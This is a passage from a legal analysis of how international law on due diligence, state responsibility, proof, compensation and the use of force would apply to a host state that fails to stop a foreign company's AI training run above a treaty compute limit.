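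The commentary applies this exception to ordinary notification, exchanges of information and information for the public, but does not mention the emergency duty in Article 17. That omission makes sense because a state's need for the facts in immediate danger outweighs the company's need for secrecy. However, Article 17 itself contains no rule for resolving a conflict between those needs.

Under the nuclear convention, a state can instead share sensitive information in confidence, which limits how recipients may use it. For AI, this is often better than withholding the information, because inspectors may need technical details to check the size of a run. But it only works if the recipients can keep the information secret, and some of them may have AI companies that compete with the one under investigation.

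Under either approach, a party to the draft agreement would still have to send what it has expressly promised to send, including the training code and data. The prevention articles do not affect existing treaty obligations.

### Who must be told

The prevention articles require A to notify the states likely to be affected. For a smelter, these are the neighbors downwind. They are much harder to identify for an AI model, which someone could use anywhere. If the danger is loss of control, every state may be affected, and if it is an attack on C's hospitals, A may not know that C is at risk until the attack begins. The International Law Commission suggests that where information could affect many states, they may exchange it through a competent international organization.

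A treaty body would therefore be the best first recipient. It could forward the report to everyone else, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents, so A would not have to guess which governments to contact. If A has not joined the agreement, it has no duty to report to that body but could still reach other states through it. Without such a body, A would have to write to C, if C had sent the warning, and to any state that A had specific reason to think was in danger.

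No general rule requires State A to tell State B about the run merely because B is the company's home state. A should usually do so anyway, because B can order the managers to stop and can demand the company's complete records. But B's government may be behind the run, in which case telling it could warn the company before anyone has secured the evidence. A should therefore preserve the records and saved files first. This need not take more than a few hours, so it doesn't justify waiting a month to tell B.

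### A poor host with one foreign campus

Suppose A is a poor country with a single large data center, a campus of 100,000 chips that a foreign company owns and runs. The company's engineers know far more about the work there than anyone in A's government.

Developing countries raised this problem during the drafting of the prevention articles. Pemmaraju connects their concern with the Bhopal disaster in India, where gas escaped from a chemical plant that Union Carbide controlled from the United States. In 1989 the rapporteur Julio Barbosa proposed that a host would have obligations only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that the host had this knowledge or the means of getting it, unless evidence showed otherwise. Many developing countries objected, because multinational companies were running plants whose risks the hosts could not assess. The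 2001 articles contain no such presumption.

The ICJ has since confirmed that a state may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures if it lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it (paragraph 283). But limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption" (paragraph 292). The International Law Commission also expects every government to maintain some vigilance, infrastructure and monitoring of hazardous activities.

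A could therefore be excused for lacking engineers who can recognize training in a chip's usage data, but it would have a much weaker excuse for never asking who the customers were. Having only one campus also makes supervision easier, since one official can keep track of the operator and its largest contracts.

Money is less of an obstacle than it seems. The Commission expects the operator to pay for prevention, while the state pays for its own administration. A 1% levy on the rent for a 146-day run on all 100,000 chips would raise about $7 million, enough to hire a small team of inspectors. A could also ask the treaty body for help. If A refused free inspectors for fear of losing the customer, a court would have little reason to be lenient.

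### A host with no power to enter

Now suppose A has plenty of engineers, but its law does not let officials enter a data center without proof of a crime, and exceeding the FLOP limit is not a crime there. A cannot use this as a defense, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prevents a party from relying on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The Alabama tribunal rejected the same excuse from Britain, which had defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily use in their domestic concerns. The International Law Commission quotes the tribunal's objection that a neutral must amend insufficient laws.

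International law treats a state's failure to pass a necessary law more strictly than its lack of technical experts, because a state controls its own legislation but cannot acquire expertise just by passing a law. If a state could escape an obligation by declining to legislate, it would in effect decide for itself whether the obligation applied.

A's officials should still not force their way in without legal authority. Dias and Coco point out that measures restricting the rights of people and companies need a legal basis in advance. Without one, A might wrong the company if its officials enter, but it might wrong C if they don't. A made its main mistake earlier, when it let foreign companies rent thousands of chips without giving anyone the power to check on them. A state that had joined the agreement only a month before would have a better explanation for lacking such a law, unless the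 agreement set a deadline for passing it.

State A may require a search warrant, because judges can hear an urgent application within hours and a warrant protects innocent companies. But if a judge takes three weeks to decide, the delay is attributable to A, because courts are organs of the state.

### A threat to sue under an investment treaty

A and B may have an investment treaty in which each promises to treat the other's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. Investors can usually bring claims directly to arbitrators. When A's inspectors ask about the run, the company's lawyers might threaten to claim hundreds of millions of dollars if A cuts the company off.

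The threat is weaker than it sounds, because many tribunals look for a commitment lasting years, and a customer that has rented chips for 58 days may not have made an "investment". A foreign owner of the data center would have a better claim to protection, but A is only suspending one customer and is not taking the building.

Arbitrators also accept that states can regulate for genuine public reasons. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over cigarette packaging rules and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs. Mexico lost a 2003 case over its refusal to renew the license of a hazardous waste landfill. The tribunal thought local political pressure explained the refusal better than the operator's minor violations, and awarded the Spanish investor about $5.5 million.

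A would be closer to Uruguay's position if it applied a published limit to everyone, gave written reasons, heard the company's side and began with a short suspension. It would be closer to Mexico's if a minister canceled the contract after a week of bad press. Writing the limit into domestic law would also help, because tribunals have refused to protect investments made illegally.

Even a strong claim by the company would not release A from its duty to C, because a treaty with B cannot take away C's rights. In the worst case, A would have to stop the run and compensate the company. A and B could avoid this by agreeing that good-faith measures to enforce the training limit do not breach their investment treaty. If the UN Security Council had ordered states to enforce the limit, Article 103 of the UN Charter would give that order priority.

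### A credible notice on day 20

Suppose A and C have both joined an agreement that requires each party to prevent runs above 10^24 FLOP. On day 20, C sends a note naming the company and the data center, with a reasoned estimate that the run will reach 2×10^24. (This leaves aside any duty to report the run in advance.) The chips perform about 3.42×10^22 operations a day, so the run stands at 6.8×10^23 and A has about nine days left:

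(10^24 − 6.84×10^23) ÷ 3.42×10^22 ≈ 9.2 days

| Day | Size of the run if it continues | A diligent response | A deficient response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.8×10^23 | The contact point acknowledges the note and orders the provider to preserve its records | The note waits in a general mailbox at the foreign ministry |
| 22 | 7.5×10^23 | The provider hands over the contract and logs, which point to one job on all 1,000 chips | Nobody has read the note |
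| 25 | 8.6×10^23 | After hearing the company, A suspends the run, secures the saved files and informs C, B and the treaty body | The technology ministry says no law lets it question a cloud provider |
| 30 | 1.03×10^24 | The run is still suspended while A and C examine the evidence | The run passes the limit |
| 45 | 1.5×10^24 | The company accepts a smaller run or leaves | The provider has deleted logs older than 30 days, including those for the first two weeks |
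| 58 | 2.0×10^24 | A sends the treaty body a final report | The company finishes and copies the model abroad, and A tells C that it found no evidence of a violation |

The diligent government read its mail, asked for a contract and did some arithmetic, none of which was technically difficult. It would still have prevented the breach even if it had waited until day 28 to suspend the run.

The deficient government is probably in breach from day 30. It had a specific warning, control over the building and enough time to act, and its lack of a law does not excuse it. Its last message to C weakens its position further, because its own inaction is part of the reason the evidence is missing.

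A could also respond well and still fail to keep the run under the limit. Suppose the company has bribed the provider's manager, who gives the inspectors a forged contract and logs showing 100 small experiments. The inspectors visit the site, find nothing inconsistent and let the work continue. On day 35, when the run has already reached 1.2×10^24 FLOP, an employee tells them the truth. A is probably not at fault for the first five days above the limit, because competent officials made a real effort and the company deceived them. From day 35, A must stop the run and tell the other parties. If it stays silent to avoid embarrassment, it commits a separate breach.

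## Proving a breach and what follows from it

State C may have a good claim against State A over the training run on the 1,000 rented chips but no court to hear it, because an international court can only judge states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Roughly 70 states have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance by a general declaration, often with exceptions, and many have accepted it for disputes under particular treaties. If A has done neither, C has to persuade it to submit this dispute, and a government that ignored C's warning has little reason to agree.

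The terms of A's consent also limit what C can argue. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice could apply only the Genocide Convention. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records overwhelming evidence of mass killings in several parts of Bosnia, but where the judges did not find genocidal intent, they could not decide whether the killings were war crimes.

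The draft agreement gives no court jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues took much of its disputes article from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but left out the language encouraging parties to refer cases to the ICJ.

State B's absence could also prevent the court from deciding C's claim. In the Monetary Gold case of 1954, the ICJ declined to decide a claim because it would first have had to rule on the responsibility of Albania, which was not a party to the case. C can avoid this problem by complaining only that A failed to police its own data center. If C argues that A was complicit in a wrong by B's government, the court probably cannot proceed without B.

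### Burden and standard of proof

A party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), the International Court of Justice added that a court may apply this rule flexibly when the other side is better placed to establish the facts (paragraph 116). Only A knows whether its ministry opened a file on C's warning, so judges could reasonably expect A to produce any such file.

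But courts will not presume that missing evidence would have helped C. In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia refused to give the court the full text of certain documents. The court did not order Serbia to produce them, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other material. It merely noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court could draw its own conclusions.

The standard of proof rises with the gravity of the charge. For genocide, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence both that the crime had occurred and that it was attributable to the state. For the failure to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

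No court has said what standard of proof would apply to a breach of a training limit. A claim that a ministry left a letter unanswered is much less grave than a claim of genocide, and should need less proof. If C alleges that A's leaders secretly helped to build a weapon, the judges will want nearly conclusive evidence. C would be wise to make the less serious claim if that is enough to get what it wants.

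### Intelligence and the provider's records

The ICJ prefers evidence produced at the time by people with direct knowledge, and gives particular weight to a state's admissions against its own interest. It is cautious about material prepared for the case or from a single source (paragraph 121). By these tests, the cloud provider's bills and usage logs are C's best evidence, because the provider made them to charge a customer before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. An estimate that C's experts made from satellite photographs is weaker.

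C cannot order the provider to hand over anything. The court can ask A for documents, but if A refuses, the court can do little more than formally note the refusal. B may be more helpful, since it can demand the company's own copies.

A former engineer could also come forward. Article X of the draft agreement would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, and would require parties to offer them asylum.

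C can also combine weak evidence. Heat images might show a building running at full power for eight weeks, an invoice might show 1,000 chips, and an engineer might mention the planned size of the run in a message. None of these alone proves that the run used 2×10^24 FLOP, but the court accepts conclusions that several independent indications support.

If C cannot publish its intelligence, C could pass it to the treaty's technical body, which could make its own inquiries. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has benefited from satellite images and documents from member states, including some on Iran's undeclared enrichment. An inspectorate's finding would probably carry more weight in court than the intelligence behind it. The ICJ treated the trial findings of the UN's war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia as "highly persuasive", partly because lawyers had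 cross-examined the witnesses. A finding based only on interviews with the provider's staff would deserve somewhat less deference.

Under the draft, A would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires only a majority of a 15-member council. Majority approval is better for collecting evidence, but the United States and China, which have the most to inspect, are less likely to accept it.

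C may be tempted to hack the provider instead. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ relied on evidence from Britain's unlawful minesweeping, so stolen logs might help C win its case, but the hack could also breach C's obligations to A.

### Who may complain

The Articles on State Responsibility distinguish between injured states and other states with a legal interest. Under Article 42, a state is injured if A owed the obligation to it individually. If A owed the obligation to a group of states, a member is injured if the breach specially affects it, as an attack on C's hospitals would affect C.

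Article 42 also covers a breach that radically changes the position of every other state bound by the obligation. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, where each party limits itself only because the others do. A training limit fits this category quite well, and on that reading every party to the agreement is injured when A lets a run exceed the limit. A might reply that one run of 2×10^24 FLOP, half the size of DeepSeek-R1's training, does not radically change any state's position. That argument is reasonable for a single run but weak if A regularly hosts such runs.

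Under Article 48, an uninjured party can still complain if the agreement protects a collective interest. Belgium used this principle to sue Senegal over its failure to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, and The Gambia used it to sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. An uninjured party may demand that A end the breach and promise not to repeat it.

Whether it can also demand money for C is less clear. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (Oyarzábal, 2026) lists this among the open questions. The International Law Commission may eventually answer it, since in 2026 it added the topic of obligations owed to the international community as a whole to its program.

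If A never joined the agreement, C must rely on customary international law. The ICJ said in its climate opinion that states owe all other states a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, but no court has said the same about AI training.

### Ending the breach

A's first duty is to stop any ongoing breach. On day 40 this means halting the run. By day 70 the run is over, although A may still owe a report on it. C can also ask for guarantees that the breach will not happen again. The most useful guarantee would be a law requiring cloud providers to report large customers.

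A final judgment usually takes years, but the ICJ can issue binding interim orders much sooner. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the court ordered it to halt its military operations 18 days after Ukraine applied. If C applied on day 20 and the court moved as fast, the order would come on day 38, eight days after the run passed the limit and 20 days before its planned end. But Russia did not obey, and the court cannot enforce its own orders. C could ask the Security Council to enforce a final judgment, but a permanent member could veto any measure.

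A must also make full reparation for the injury it caused, through restitution, compensation or satisfaction. The legal scholar Foster, writing about the climate opinion, mentions apologies, public acknowledgments and formal judicial declarations as forms of satisfaction. Even a declaration would be useful, because it would establish that A owed the duty, which is the point other hosts are most likely to dispute.

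### Why compensation is hard to get

The ICJ awards money only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the state's breach and the damage. According to Oyarzábal, the court explained in the climate opinion that this link is required for reparation, not for responsibility. C can therefore prove that A broke the law but receive no money because it can't prove the link.

In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the court found that Serbia had failed to use its influence to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men. But it could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* gives this as the reason the judges thought reparations inappropriate. They treated their declaration that Serbia had breached its duty as sufficient satisfaction. The Nuhanovic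 Foundation's *Reparations Database* summarizes an article by the legal scholar Andrea Gattini, who calls the reasoning contradictory and the court uncreative for not compensating the victims' heirs. Gattini also notes that Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money.

Victims of a state's failure to prevent harm will find the test very hard to meet, because they have to prove what would have happened if the state had behaved properly.

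In 2022 the same court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for the damage of the 1998–2003 war: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Uganda was to pay in five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on September 1, 2026, according to *Armed activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a commentary on the judgment. The Phnom Penh Post's *UN court orders Uganda pay DRC 325m war compensation* puts the total at less than a thirtieth of what Congo had demanded.

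Much of this award was for harm done by Ugandan soldiers, who killed civilians, destroyed villages and looted minerals. Their conduct was attributable to Uganda, so its responsibility for that harm did not depend on a failure of vigilance. Vigilance mattered in Ituri, a district that Uganda occupied, where it also had to prevent abuses by rebels acting on their own account. Elsewhere the court had found no breach of vigilance, so it awarded nothing for rebel groups that Uganda did not control, though it left open claims based on Uganda's active support for one of them (paragraphs 82–84). Because the court set a single sum for each kind of damage, nobody can calculate how much of the $325 million was for failures of vigilance.

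The court's treatment of Ituri matters more to C than the amount. The court reversed the burden of proof on causation there, so Uganda owed reparation for a particular injury unless it showed that the injury did not result from its failings as an occupier (paragraph 78). Uganda invoked the Bosnian Genocide judgment, but the court rejected the comparison because that case had not involved an occupation (paragraph 96).

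C can argue for the same reversal because A controls its data centers at least as firmly as Uganda controlled Ituri, and holds most of the evidence. But an occupier has special duties toward the people under its power, and under Corfu Channel, a state's control of its own territory does not shift the burden of proof. C will more likely get some flexibility about evidence than a full reversal.

### The missing link between the run and the damage

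Suppose A ignored C's warning, the company finished its model, and a year later criminals used a copy to shut down hospitals in C. C is in a better position than Bosnia was on the first part of the causal chain, because Serbia could only have pressured the Bosnian Serb army, whereas A could have switched off the chips. A will answer that the company would have moved its saved files abroad and resumed within a day, and C will reply that a diligent government would have secured those files.

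The second part, from the model to the hospitals, is harder. If the criminals could have done the same with a model that anyone can download, the run made no difference. Suppose there was a 70% chance that A's intervention would have ended the project for good, and then a 50% chance that the attack would have failed without this model:

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

On these invented figures, the attack would probably have happened anyway. The ICJ has no settled practice of awarding 35% of the loss in such a case. It rejected Congo's request for 45% of all the damage from the war, but mainly because that figure reflected the share of territory under Ugandan influence and had no basis in law or fact. It also said that other causes do not release a state from all reparation (paragraph 97).

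The criminals' own decision need not break the chain of causation. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that states should answer for the foreseeable effects of AI systems they deploy in cyber operations, even when an adversary exploits a known weakness. Misuse of a powerful model is foreseeable. But A deployed nothing, so his argument would have to be extended considerably to cover A's failure to stop a customer from building a dangerous system.

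Another factor Oyarzábal mentions is whether the harm falls within the purpose of the rule the state broke. This could count against C. The draft agreement exists to prevent superintelligence, so A could argue that an attack on hospitals with an ordinary model is a different kind of harm from the one the limit was meant to prevent.

C has a better chance of recovering what it spent because of the breach. In 2018 the ICJ ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for unlawful activities in a border wetland. About $236,000 was for expenses such as monitoring flights, which were easy to link to those activities. Once C proves that A caused an injury, proving the exact amount is also less of an obstacle, because the court can estimate a global sum within the range the evidence supports.

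### The International Law Commission's work on compensation

The existing rules give judges little help with any of this. Shao calls them "strikingly thin and abstract" in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*. Paparinskis (2024) starts from a 1920s formula in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, the proposal that brought the subject to the Commission. Under that formula, a state pays the value of what it cannot restore and, if necessary, damages for further loss.

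The Commission considered Paparinskis's first report in 2026 but adopted no draft text on the subject that year. It asked its secretariat for a memorandum for the session after next, which should fall in 2028.

In the July debate, Oyarzábal argued that compensation should depend on the kind of obligation a state has broken, and wanted the Commission to explain how directness, foreseeability and the other tests of causation relate to each other instead of choosing one label. That explanation would help with failures to prevent harm, where the choice of test can decide the case. Oyarzábal also supported a safeguard against crippling awards. It would protect a poor host that faced a bill for billions after earning $140,000 in tax from a training run, but it would leave the victims with the rest of the loss.

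### Repairing the breach once a model exists

Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrong, unless this is impossible or out of all proportion to the benefit. For a training run, the obvious form is to delete the model. Whether that achieves anything depends on where the copies are:

| Where the model is | What A can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only on servers in A | Order the provider to delete it | Nobody can be certain that no copy left |
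| Also with the company in B | Delete the local copies and ask B to act | B's cooperation decides the outcome |
| Published for anyone to download | Apologize, pay and improve its supervision | The model stays in circulation |

Deletion can also destroy evidence, so A should first preserve the logs and a digital fingerprint of the files, which inspectors could use to recognize another copy later. Alternatively, A could put the model in the custody of the treaty's technical body, which could test how dangerous it is. Custody makes sense while the dispute continues, but it is unattractive as a permanent arrangement because a collection of prohibited models would be a valuable target for theft.

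Article XI of the draft agreement allows the Executive Council to require a violator to give up AI hardware or accept more monitoring, but it does not mention the model. Taking away the 1,000 chips would prevent another run but would not affect a model file that the company had already copied. The parties could fix this gap by adding a power to order the surrender or deletion of models from prohibited runs, binding on the home state as well as the host.

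### Countermeasures

If A refuses to do anything, C can act without waiting for a court. It can always take unfriendly measures that break no obligation, such as refusing visas or ending voluntary aid. If C is an injured state, Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility also allow it to temporarily withhold something it legally owes A, such as access to AI chips guaranteed by an agreement.

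The conditions are strict:

- A must actually have broken an obligation to C. If the company deceived careful inspectors, C has no right to take countermeasures against A.
- The purpose must be to make A comply, not to punish it, and the effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- C must first call on A to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
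- The measure must be proportionate to the injury, and C must end it once A complies.
- C may not use or threaten force, or violate fundamental human rights.

A cyber operation that paused the run without damaging anything might meet these conditions if A had ignored a clear warning. An operation that burned out the chips or cut power to the neighborhood probably would not. Uninjured states have a weaker position because Article 54 leaves open whether they may take countermeasures.

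### Five days to answer

Article XI of the draft agreement begins with a faster version of this exchange, in which A must acknowledge C's complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If C complained on day 20, A's answer would be due on day 25. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, so under its deadline the answer would be due on day 30, the day the run passes the limit.

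If the answer is unsatisfactory, C can ask the Executive Council for help, including an inspection. The Council could still get inspectors into the building before day 30, but only if its members agreed within three or four days. If the Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions. General law allows this because parties to a treaty can agree on special consequences for breaking it.

### "Protective Actions" and the ban on force

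Article XII is much harder to defend. It authorizes each party to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must publish its reasons, and the Executive Council reviews the action. Other parties agree not to treat an action that meets the conditions as aggression.

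The draft presumes that any unauthorized run above the limit aims at superintelligence, so even the run in the example would meet the first condition for an attack.

An armed attack on the data center cannot be a countermeasure, because countermeasures may not involve force, and it would need an exception to the UN Charter's ban on force. Article XII relies on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack, and nobody can say that an attack will follow. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

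Scher and colleagues cite more recent precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that governments sometimes use force against a technology they fear, but not that the law allows it. The UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea are much better precedents, because the Security Council imposed them.

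Supporters of Article XII can answer that the Charter's drafters never imagined a technology that might kill everyone before a victim could respond. If that is the real danger, waiting for an armed attack makes self-defense useless. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it is less persuasive as a reading of the present law because it would let each government decide for itself when a rival's research had become intolerable.

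The parties cannot solve the problem by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties. A party has arguably consented in advance to attacks on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent is valid, especially if the government objects at the time of the attack. A non-party has not consented, and neither has a state that withdrew, though Article XV says a state that withdrew would remain subject to Protective Actions.

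A lawful version of Article XII would keep the sanctions, allow inspectors to disable hardware with the host's consent, and require Security Council authorization for any use of force. The United States and China, which would lead the agreement, could each veto that authorization, as could Britain, France and Russia.
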